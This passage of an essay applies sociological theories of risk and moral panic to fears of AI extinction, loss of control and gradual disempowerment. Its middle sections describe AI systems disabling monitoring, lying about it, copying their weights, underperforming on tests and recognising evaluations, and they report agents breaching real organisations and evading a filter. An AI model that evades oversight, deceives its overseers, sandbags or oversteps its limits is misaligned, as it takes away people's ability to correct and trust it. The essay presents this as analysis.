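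If Beck is right, every fear of a hazard contains a moral judgment. Hazards still differ from threats to the moral order in how widely people share the judgments involved. The fear in the lead example rests on the judgment that it is bad for children to have damaged brains, which communists, Catholics and shareholders in the smelter all accept. Alarm at the decline of Sunday observance rests on a judgment that many people reject.

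Disagreements over values usually arise a little later, when people have to decide how much danger is acceptable and for what purpose. Beck's example is nuclear power. Engineers calculate that an accident is very unlikely, and opponents answer that any probability is too high if one accident means annihilation. The two sides may agree on the engineers' number, and neither wants anybody to die. They disagree about whether cheap electricity is worth a small chance of catastrophe. Physicists can predict how a meltdown would affect people nearby, but physics cannot settle that disagreement.

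### Choosing which dangers to fear

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further than Beck. No society can worry about every danger, so each has to select some and neglect others. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people choose according to their moral and political order, fearing the dangers that help justify the way of life they already prefer.

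The idea came from Douglas's earlier work on taboo, where she noticed that people tend to connect sickness, famine and natural disasters with conduct that breaks their group's rules. A shared belief that adultery brings bad harvests, for example, would give people a reason to avoid adultery and someone to blame when the crops fail.

*Risk and Culture* applies the same reasoning to American disputes about air pollution and nuclear power. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people in close-knit, egalitarian groups tend to fear environmental disaster because the fear gives them a reason to restrict the businesses that make some people much richer than others. Individualists and people comfortable with hierarchy tend to dismiss the same dangers because admitting them would invite interference with private business and criticism of those in charge.

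Some survey evidence supports the theory. Karl Dake, one of Wildavsky's students, measured people's cultural outlooks and found that they correlated with which risks people worried about. Later researchers refined his measures and extended the work to other hazards. Critics reply that outlook explains only a modest part of the differences in people's worries. They also call the theory circular, which would be a serious fault if the questions used to identify egalitarians already ask how they feel about business.

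The main objection, though, is that the dangers are still real. The *New York Times* headlined the political theorist Langdon Winner's review of the book "Pollution as Delusion". Radiation damages cells in the same way whatever a person's values. Even if we knew exactly why some Americans worried about reactors in 1982, we would not know how likely a reactor was to melt down. Douglas did not dispute this. She wrote in *Risk and Blame* (1992) that the reality of the dangers was not at issue, and that she was explaining how people make dangers political.

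That concession makes the theory less exciting but more useful. It explains what people attend to and whom they blame. It also applies to people who feel calm, so using it to explain away only fears is incomplete. If egalitarians have a motive for believing reactors are dangerous, people who run companies have a motive for believing they are safe.

### From risk to morals and back

Garland observes that reactions to risk usually begin with health and threats to life but "often end by questioning the morality of specific ways of life". With climate change, for example, concern about heat, floods and failed harvests soon leads to arguments about flying and eating steak. Someone who flies to Spain every summer may hear a warning about sea levels as a criticism of his character, which it sometimes is.

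People have partly come to treat some hazards as moral matters, which was Cohen's condition for the distinction to disappear. But the floods do not depend on whether people disapprove of flying, because a flight emits the same amount of carbon dioxide either way.

Moral concerns can also be restated as concerns about risk. Smoczyński reports the legal sociologist Alan Hunt's view that in the twentieth century talk of virtue and vice gave way to claims about the harm that conduct does to oneself or to others. A Victorian might have called drunkenness a sin, where later generations would talk about liver disease and road deaths. This shift is central to Sean Hier's theory of moral panics. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, repeat his example of the drunk driver. Governments tell everyone to drink responsibly, and the drunk driver is the dangerous person whom responsible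 drinkers must avoid becoming. Hier thinks a panic breaks out when people see such appeals failing and single out an identifiable group as the danger.

People who dislike drinking for religious reasons have a strong incentive to talk about accidents. Listeners can't tell a campaigner's real concern from the vocabulary alone, but they also can't assume that the talk of harm is a disguise, because drunk drivers kill people. Rohloff and Wright report Critcher's worry that Hier's approach could cover almost any topic. The worry is justified, since nearly every rule about conduct has some connection with harm.

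Furedi, in *Culture of Fear*, says that panics about technology or the environment have a structure very similar to that of fears about risky relations between people. That may be true of the headlines, the experts and the demands for action. Garland thinks that once people start to question ways of life, little may separate a moral panic from a reaction to risk except the scale of the problem and the moral attitude of observers. This leaves out the kind of harm involved. A town might respond to a gas leak and a nudist beach with similar public meetings, angry letters and calls for the mayor to resign, but only the gas leak could cause an explosion.

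### Three questions about a feared threat

Many arguments about panic confuse what people fear, why they think it is bad, and how they react. Someone who says "moral panic" is usually describing the reaction, while someone who answers "but people are dying" is describing what people fear. Both may be right, as they were about AIDS, though each may think they have refuted the other.

Rohloff and Wright quote the introduction to Cohen's third edition, in which he says that research on panics tried to expose reactions as excessive, ideologically slanted and aimed at the wrong target. These are separate criticisms, since a reaction can be slanted and aimed at the wrong target without being excessive. For instance, a country might spend the right amount on fighting an epidemic and blame the wrong people for it.

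Three questions help to distinguish these matters, though none of the sociologists discussed so far proposes them as a test.

1. What would people lose if the thing they fear happened?
2. Is that loss bad only by the values of one group?
3. What evidence would show that the threat is real, or that people have exaggerated it?

The first question is what people fear. The answer has to name a loss, such as stolen money, injuries and sometimes deaths, rather than its cause, such as muggers. People often fear more than one loss. The British in 1972, for example, also feared losing an orderly country. Each loss needs its own answers to the other two questions.

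The second question is whose values make the loss bad. Beck showed that all fears involve values, so it is no use asking whether a particular fear does. The losses that almost everyone would regret include more than injury and death. Being robbed of a week's wages is one example, even if the victim is unhurt. Other losses matter only to people who share a particular moral code.

The mugging dispute broke down over the third question because Hall and colleagues had not said what a proportionate reaction would be. It is best to try to answer that question before looking at the evidence. The loudness of the reaction isn't evidence either way, since people have reacted loudly to both real and imaginary dangers. The answers to the first two questions don't settle the third, because a fear can concern death, which everyone thinks is bad, and still be unfounded.

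The fear of satanic abuse was of that kind. Children would have lost their safety and perhaps their lives, and almost anyone would care about that. American fundamentalists also feared for a Christian country, but other people did not need to share that fear to worry about the children. On the third question, organised groups that tortured and killed children would have left traces, such as injuries, bodies, missing children, or members who confessed and could lead the police to a site. The British government asked the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine to investigate, and in 1994 she reported on 84 alleged cases. She found no evidence of satanic abuse in any of them. In three, abusers had used some kind of ritual, but it was not satanic and served mainly to help them abuse children and keep the children quiet.

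The lack of evidence matters a lot here, because investigators looked for it and crimes like these are hard to hide. It is also what justifies calling the alarm a delusion. Smoczyński's history of American Protestantism may explain why people believed the stories, but it could explain this equally well if some of the stories had been true.

AIDS raised fears for both lives and values, which need to be judged separately. Death is bad by nearly anyone's values, and the evidence soon confirmed the danger. Patients died, researchers identified the virus, and from 1985 a blood test could show who carried it. Anderton and people who agreed with him also feared losing a code of sexual conduct. That loss was bad only to people who held the code, so someone who saw nothing wrong with homosexuality lost nothing when gay men lived openly.

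It is much harder to say what evidence could have tested the moral verdict that AIDS was a punishment. The virus passes through blood and semen and from mothers to babies, and it infected faithful wives and thousands of haemophiliacs whose medicine came from donated blood. But someone who held that verdict could call these people innocent victims and still apply it to everyone else. No medical discovery could have changed his mind, so his opponents had to argue with him about sexual morality. They could call the verdict a moral panic and still take every precaution against the virus.

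## Extinction and loss of control as physical threats

The people who fear AI most have tried to explain how it could kill everyone. Their explanations are detailed enough to show what people would lose and whether the loss would matter to more than one group, but they are less useful for judging whether the danger is real.

### The statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed it, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and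 Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta, which also builds large AI systems, did not sign.

The German broadcaster DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the statement came with a preamble more than twice as long. In it, the organisers explained that they had kept the statement short to open up discussion, and that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The short statement also let people sign without agreeing on anything else. It does not describe how AI would kill everyone, or give a date or a probability.

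The signatories compared AI with two things that kill people, rather than with television or the decline of the family, which makes clear that they had physical harm in mind.

The press release's headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but the statement calls only for similar priority and does not claim that the two are equally likely. The release also cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Respondents could have agreed because they expected a machine to kill them or because they thought their grandchildren would never learn to write, so the poll does not measure how many Americans feared that AI would kill them.

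### How people could lose control of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by a large group of experts led by Bengio and published in February 2026, limits the term "loss of control" to cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". These scenarios are hypothetical. For one to occur, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity.

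Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its cloud computing, with permission to open accounts and spend money. Because of a flaw in its training, the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. The company's monitoring software interferes with that goal, so the system disables the software and reports that everything is normal. It then copies itself to machines it has rented elsewhere. When the staff notice and shut down the original, the copies keep running.

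Researchers have seen crude versions of several of these steps in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. One group demonstrated the flaw in the goal by training an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

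The same report also gives reasons for caution about this evidence. As of February 2026, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they tended to lose track of long tasks. They usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Some experts thought human extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

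The first of the three questions is what people would lose. By definition they would lose the power to stop or correct a system, but what else they lost would depend on what the system did. Some people might freeze if it ran a power grid in winter, while most would just be annoyed if it ran an advertising campaign. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. It might leave people alive in a "dystopic" future or permanently marginalize them.

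Nor would everyone regret losing control as such. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that somebody might direct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice, or because he thought that people should have less control over AI. As people grow attached to AI systems, some may want to free them on ethical grounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, also includes deliberate release among the ways control could be lost. I doubt many

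 of these people would still approve if the system they had freed turned off their heating. The harm that nearly everyone would regret comes from what an uncontrolled system might do to them, and the most extreme version of that harm is death.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue for the extreme version of this concern in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at everything, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers (2025) summarizes the book's central claim as being that losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome.

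MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay for a general audience, sets out much the same argument in stages. It begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing it better than any human. MIRI's researchers expect something similar in science, business and war, partly because computers are fast and developers can add hardware to them much more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull.

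They then argue that such a system would pursue goals persistently, since finishing a long and difficult task requires working around obstacles. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but adjusts its plan to whatever the opponent does and keeps playing to win.

The next claim is that an AI's goals would be wrong. Developers train a network until its behaviour looks right instead of writing its goals directly, and they can't reliably check what produces the behaviour. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which "trained" people to pass on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to good food and now leads them to doughnuts.

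Together, these claims imply that people would be obstacles to an AI's goals. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, anyone standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is anyone who tries to change the goal or switch the system off, because that makes the ball less likely to reach the top. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more energy, materials and influence, so a powerful system would compete with people for these things.

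This threat doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". For instance, a system that kept building power stations and factories without limit would eventually make the planet too hot for human bodies to stand.

The reviewer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven and identified three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system arrived.

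The analogy with evolution illustrates the first difficulty. No one inspected the human brain as it evolved and corrected its flaws, whereas developers test their systems constantly and retrain them when they misbehave. MIRI replies that retraining shapes a system's surface behavior, and that lessons from weaker systems may not apply to a superintelligence, which people would have to get right on the first serious attempt. Much of the disagreement is about whether those lessons carry over. If they do, developers can correct their mistakes on systems too weak to kill anyone.

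### Everyone, including the developers

Even someone unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction can see that the harm would be physical, because people would die whatever they valued. A bishop and an atheist could both regard this as bad without agreeing about anything else, so extinction would not be a loss only by one group's values.

Extinction caused by AI would also kill the people who built the system. This makes it an extreme case of Beck's boomerang effect, in which risks "sooner or later" reach those who produce them. A farmer could spread nitrates for thirty years and die before they reached the groundwater, but a developer whose AI killed everyone could not escape the consequences.

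Investors and staff at AI companies may become rich before any catastrophe, while a fisherman in Senegal would get little of the money and die just as they would. If the developers think a catastrophe is unlikely, the risk may look reasonable to them, but the fisherman never agreed to it.

Developers aren't necessarily careful just because they share the danger. If Anthropic stopped building AI and OpenAI continued, Anthropic's staff would still die in any catastrophe that OpenAI caused, and they would also have given up their income. A company that reasons this way may keep building AI even though its chief executive thinks the technology might kill him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions competitive pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards.

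Loss of control would threaten everyone equally only if it ended in extinction. A milder disaster would harm some people more than others. If AI agents damaged a country's electricity supply and nobody could stop them for a month, for example, hospitals with generators would cope better than those without.

Beck's later work fits the extreme case better than his line about smog does. In his London School of Economics lecture *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) said that global risks have no fixed location, cannot be calculated and cannot be compensated for. Modern societies had tolerated accidents because someone could pay for the damage afterwards. Beck said that this is no longer possible with irreversible dangers, and that in many areas people also cannot learn by trial and error. MIRI's researchers make nearly the same point when they object that developers could not learn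 from a mistake that killed everyone.

### A hazard that behaves like an opponent

Unlike smog, which does not react when someone buys an air filter, an AI system that pursues a goal might well react to an attempt to stop it. This is the most important difference between AI and the hazards Beck wrote about.

AI is easier to cast as a villain than a pollutant is, because it can produce threats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", though nobody had intended it to produce such messages. These messages make a better newspaper story than a reading of nitrate in groundwater, and people may come to feel about AI as they would about a criminal. The danger can still be real, just as wolves were villains in children's stories and also killed sheep.

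Loss of control also doesn't require a villain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, thousands of ordinary AI agents might buy and sell electricity for different firms. None plans to seize the grid, but if they respond to one another so fast that the operators can't keep it stable, there is nobody to hate except perhaps the firms.

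Beck had his own reason to treat opponents separately. The abstract of his 2006 lecture distinguishes ecological and financial dangers, which are "side effects" of actions taken for other reasons, from terrorist attacks, which are "intentional catastrophes". Terrorists deliberately seek out and exploit a society's weak points, so chance and accident no longer explain what happens. He does not develop the distinction in the lecture itself.

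An AI takeover does not fit neatly on either side of the line between accidental and intentional harm. For the company that built the system, the deaths would be a side effect, much as dying forests were for the owners of power stations. On Soares's account, they might also be a side effect of the AI's activity. But if the system incapacitated people to stop them from switching it off, the harm would serve its goal, and it would be odd to call it an accident. If a person had released the system in order to kill, the catastrophe would be intentional in Beck's sense.

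The practical difference is in how people protect themselves. An engineer can replace a weak valve in a reactor without the reactor adapting to the repair, but terrorists will look for another way in when one is blocked. An AI capable enough to get around safeguards would be an unintended side effect, like pollution, but would respond to precautions as terrorists do. Beck's distinction, which he drew for the dangers of 2006, does not cover that combination.

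He did warn in the lecture that a combination of AI, genetic modification and communications technology could undermine the state's monopoly of force and lead to "an individualization of war". His concern there was what people might do with the technology.

### Judging a danger before anyone has died

Nobody has died in an AI takeover, but Beck would not have thought this a reason for calm. In the lecture, he defined risk as "the anticipation of catastrophe" and said that once the disaster happens it is no longer a risk. The risks he discussed, though, usually had effects that could already be measured, such as DDT in milk or dead trees. With AI, researchers have to measure abilities and tendencies that might one day lead to deaths.

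The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly recognise when researchers are evaluating them. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring test result may therefore mean that a system is safe, or that it behaves differently when tested.

If people worried about AI treat bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of deception, no result could reassure them. They need to say in advance what evidence would, such as monitoring of real use that reliably catches deliberate attempts to get past it, over several generations of increasingly capable systems.

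The information scientist Mohamed El Louadi thinks the record so far is evidence against these threats. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) pointed out that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good first described machines that improve themselves, nobody had seen sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment, meaning an AI with harmful goals of its own. His table of AI risks lists the impact of misaligned superintelligence as "None observed". It would be unreasonable to demand an observed extinction, but El Louadi also asked for earlier signs, which is fair.

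In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations, some as early as April, during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run.

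These break-ins harmed the security of the organisations and the confidentiality of their systems. They did not harm anybody's life or health.

They do weaken the objection that AI agents cross boundaries only in contrived laboratory exercises, because the organisations were real. They also bear on MIRI's argument, because the agents went beyond the limits their developers intended while working on tasks that people had set them. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

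The incidents fall well short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because the companies could still stop the agents once they knew what had happened, and regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Many of the agents were also being tested on hacking, so they were doing roughly what their testers had asked for, but to the wrong people. That is a serious failure, but weaker evidence than a break-in by an agent whose job was to book flights would have been.

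The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, describes the evidence so far as concerning "specific component capabilities", not as showing that current systems can cause a full loss of control. The summer's events fit that description. They are better evidence about whether agents will overstep their limits than about whether people could stop much more capable agents from doing so. The prediction that everyone will die depends on the answers to both questions.

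### People who would accept replacement

Some people agree that AI may replace humanity but don't regard this as a disaster. If it need not be one, perhaps extinction is a threat to values after all.

The roboticist Hans Moravec took this view in his 1999 book *Robot*. He thought intelligent machines might displace us from existence, but he regarded them as our children and advised people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in a 2017 article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argued that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, "we should engineer our extinction" and leave them the planet's resources.

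The computer scientist Richard Sutton has also argued that people should prepare for a succession to AI instead of resisting it. He wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, with Andrew Barto, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The two evidently disagree about this despite their comparable expertise.

The end of humanity could involve two losses, the deaths of the people now alive and the end of the human line. Shiller's argument for accepting human extinction depends on there being fairly little harm to existing people, which would hardly be true if a machine killed them. Moravec's "bow out" suggests a retirement. Neither defends the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict, in which several billion people die without their consent.

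Suppose instead that people chose to have fewer and fewer children over three centuries while artificial beings took over their cities. Nobody would die early, but many people would still think this a terrible end to human history, while Moravec might think it a happy one. That dispute is about values, so an objection to this slow replacement would have much more in common with a fear for the moral order than a fear of being killed does.

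Defenders of replacement can argue that preferring human survival is like any other group loyalty. According to Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side against digital life. This is a clever reply to the second question, whether a loss is bad only by one group's values. But humanity includes everyone the loss would kill, and people don't need loyalty to their species to object to their own deaths.

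The argument for replacement also assumes that the successors would be worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in their book whether giving way to something smarter would be "a meaningful end to humanity". *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page on the book's website, adds that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". MIRI expects an AI's goals to be unpredictable by-products of its training, so the successor might fill the planet with machinery that has no experiences and does nothing anyone would value. Moravec would have as much reason as Yudkowsky to fear that outcome. Part of this disagreement is therefore about what such systems would be like, and evidence could bear on that part.

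People who welcome humanity's replacement by machines, such as Hans Moravec, differ from others in their values about whether humanity ought to continue. That disagreement does not make a lethal AI a threat to values, just as radiation does not become one because a few people do not mind dying. If someone who welcomed replacement deliberately released a dangerous system, it would also kill neighbours who did not share his view.

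## Disempowerment: losing influence without being injured

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, most of them only trying to save money or keep up with a rival. Unlike a sudden takeover, this could take decades.

Losing influence is hard to place in either of Garland's categories, because it isn't an injury and isn't obviously an offence against anyone's moral code.

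### Why companies and governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why modern societies serve their members as well as they do. People deliberately influence companies and governments by voting, striking or boycotting products. They also have influence they never consciously use, because companies and governments need them.

A person in a rich country can buy coffee although hardly any of the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it have heard of her. They supply it because they want her money, and she has money because somebody pays her to work. Most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century.

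Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to grant their subjects a voice. Even a dictator depends on police officers who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has a similar but looser limit. Customs and beliefs have always spread from person to person, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear. These limits still allow a great deal of cruelty, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that rulers and employers who need people can't neglect them completely, not that existing societies are just.

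### What happens when AI does the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there may be no other work to move to. A firm that insists on human managers would lose customers to one that doesn't, and a student who expects AI to do the accounts has little reason to study accountancy. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every job.

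*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds an earlier stage, in which workers will compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If the people using assistants win because they are faster, and their work reflects the assistant's values more than their own, the work may drift away from what people want even though it is still credited to humans.

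The nearest precedent for governments is oil revenue, which makes a government less dependent on its taxpayers and often less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies' profits to have the same effect. Automating the jobs of police and soldiers would also remove officers who might refuse an order.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning enormous sums from it. Established institutions can evidently survive when a government has income besides taxes. But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

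AI could also weaken the limit on harmful ideas, since machines could pass them to one another whether or not the ideas did people any good. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

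### How one loss leads to another

People who lost economic influence might hope to protect themselves through politics, or the other way round. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work, because money, law and public opinion can be used against people as easily as to help them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and smokers. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could similarly fund campaigns against laws that protected human jobs.

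A remedy for one kind of disempowerment can worsen another. Suppose a government taxes five AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous income. Everybody can buy food, but citizens lose political leverage because they depend on the government for their living and it no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from AI propaganda would also have more power over what they read.

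Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of important decisions, but expect these to delay disempowerment at best. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. A country that gives up the benefits of AI may also fall behind countries that don't.

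### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

A gradual process may still end suddenly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. In a decisive catastrophe, such as the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken a society over many years until an event that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

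Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then hackers cut off power to billions of people. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's story and the account by Kulveit and colleagues are both gradual, but Kasirzadeh's ends in physical harm, with power outages and injuries. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, even though the power may stay on and the economy may grow faster than ever.

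Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted life everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but not that societies could not recover, since most did within a few years.

### Would people put up with it?

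The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out resistance. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. In their accounts, people lose their jobs and their influence and mostly don't resist.

History suggests that people would resist losing influence to AI. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike over AI, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on its use when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička expects people who lose work or independence to organise against a bloc of people whose living depends on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to go different ways because their institutions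 differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

Jedlička's complaint about feedback is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and stop the process. They answered that whatever people used to resist would also come under pressure. A government that taxes AI companies to support its citizens slows the process, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason why that might backfire, and Jedlička does not explain why it wouldn't.

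The disagreement depends largely on timing. The Hollywood writers won some limits on AI because the studios needed writers. A strike by people whom nobody needs costs their employers nothing. If wages rise before they collapse, workers will feel least like striking during the years when a strike would still succeed. The Luddites, however, lost even though the mill owners still needed workers. Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime and had soldiers to enforce the law.

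Jedlička's best point is that people also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and if enough people believe a forecast of disempowerment, voters could prevent it while they still can. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it grows strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

Jedlička concedes that some futures may end in disempowerment, and that events could largely follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His argument makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the struggle he expects.

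### When powerlessness leads to hunger

People can fear losing influence because of what it leads to. AI systems and people would need some of the same things, including land and energy. If the owners of a data centre can pay more for a river's water than the farmers downstream, the farmers will go without. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which food becomes unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing, and compare its inhabitants with "cattle in an industrial farm". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford what they need to survive.

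The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, believes there is a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand over control of the Earth in a way that leads to their extinction, through pollution, war or exhausted resources.

For this fear, the first two of the three questions have simple answers. People would lose food, health and eventually their lives, and nearly everyone would think that bad. The loss is a material hazard even though it comes from a change in who has power, just as a famine is physical even when government policy causes it.

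The third question, about evidence, is harder. People need not starve when their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people kept only 1 per cent of it, they would have as much in total as they have now. They could still be deprived if something they need, such as farmland, does not grow, or if whoever controls the other 99 per cent stops honouring their claim to the 1 per cent. Anyone predicting mass deprivation therefore has to explain why governments that could feed people cheaply would fail to do so. The comparison with oil states gives one possible reason, but many oil-rich governments subsidise food and fuel to keep their populations quiet.

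### A comfortable world

People can also think that losing influence is bad in itself. To find out whether it is, we have to imagine a world where losing influence leads to nothing else bad.

Suppose AI systems run everything well. Nobody is poor, and almost nobody gets seriously ill before the age of ninety. People fall in love, play football and argue about films. They still elect a parliament every four years, and it still debates, but its votes have no effect.

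The people of one town love their river. The AI systems decide to dam it, and 90 per cent of the townspeople vote against the dam. The systems build it anyway, give everybody a better house on higher ground, and send a polite letter that accurately explains the benefits. The people are healthier than before.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a possible outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose "meaningful influence over civilization's direction". They count this, alongside extinction, among the ways humanity could be eliminated, but acknowledge that calling it an existential catastrophe involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

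People in the imagined world have lost a power that people now hold together, though each of them has very little of it. A single vote almost never decides a national election today, and plenty of towns have lost a river they wanted to keep, so a sceptic could say that the imagined world is not so different from ours. But governments do change course when enough people change their minds, and have sometimes cancelled dams after protests. The systems in the imagined world would ignore the whole of humanity even if it agreed on something.

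### Swiss women and the kind master

Disenfranchisement shows that people can be disempowered while remaining fairly comfortable. In 1960, Swiss women lived in one of the richest and safest countries in the world but could not vote in national elections. Swiss men had rejected women's suffrage by two to one the year before and did not approve it until 1971. A doctor's wife in Zurich might have eaten better and lived longer than most voters in Europe, but she could still fairly complain that other people made the laws she lived under without having to consult her.

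The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with such arrangements in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that freedom means not being under anyone's power to interfere at will, which he calls non-domination. His example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. Many philosophers have thought that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, but on that view the slave is free, which seems absurd. His master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood.

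By Pettit's standard, people in the comfortable world are not free, however pleasant their lives are. They choose their own dinners and marriages only because the systems do not interfere.

One can doubt that people are harmed merely by depending on AI systems that treat them well. A slave with a kind master seems badly off partly because masters do change their minds, and a slave who has to flatter his master to stay safe is already suffering. If we knew for certain that the systems would always stay kind, people would not have to fear such a change. Someone who thinks freedom is only the absence of interference would then say that people had lost little.

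The Swiss case suggests that they would have lost more than that. Women wanted the vote partly in case men became cruel, but they also objected to being treated as unable to judge public matters when they were able to. The AI case differs because the systems might judge better than people, and might know more about floods, crops and disease than any parliament. But the townspeople could accept all the facts in the letter and still prefer the river to the houses, and knowing more about dams does not give anyone the right to make that choice for them.

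Pettit's idea fits some versions of disempowerment better than others. He holds that only an agent, meaning a person or an organised group, can dominate, and that a mere system or network can't. If one AI system or a few owners ruled, there would be a master. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no master, only thousands of firms and agencies responding to one another. What people lose is therefore better described as political standing, meaning their say in the decisions that govern them, because they can lose that whether or not anyone rules over them.

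### Rank, safety or a say

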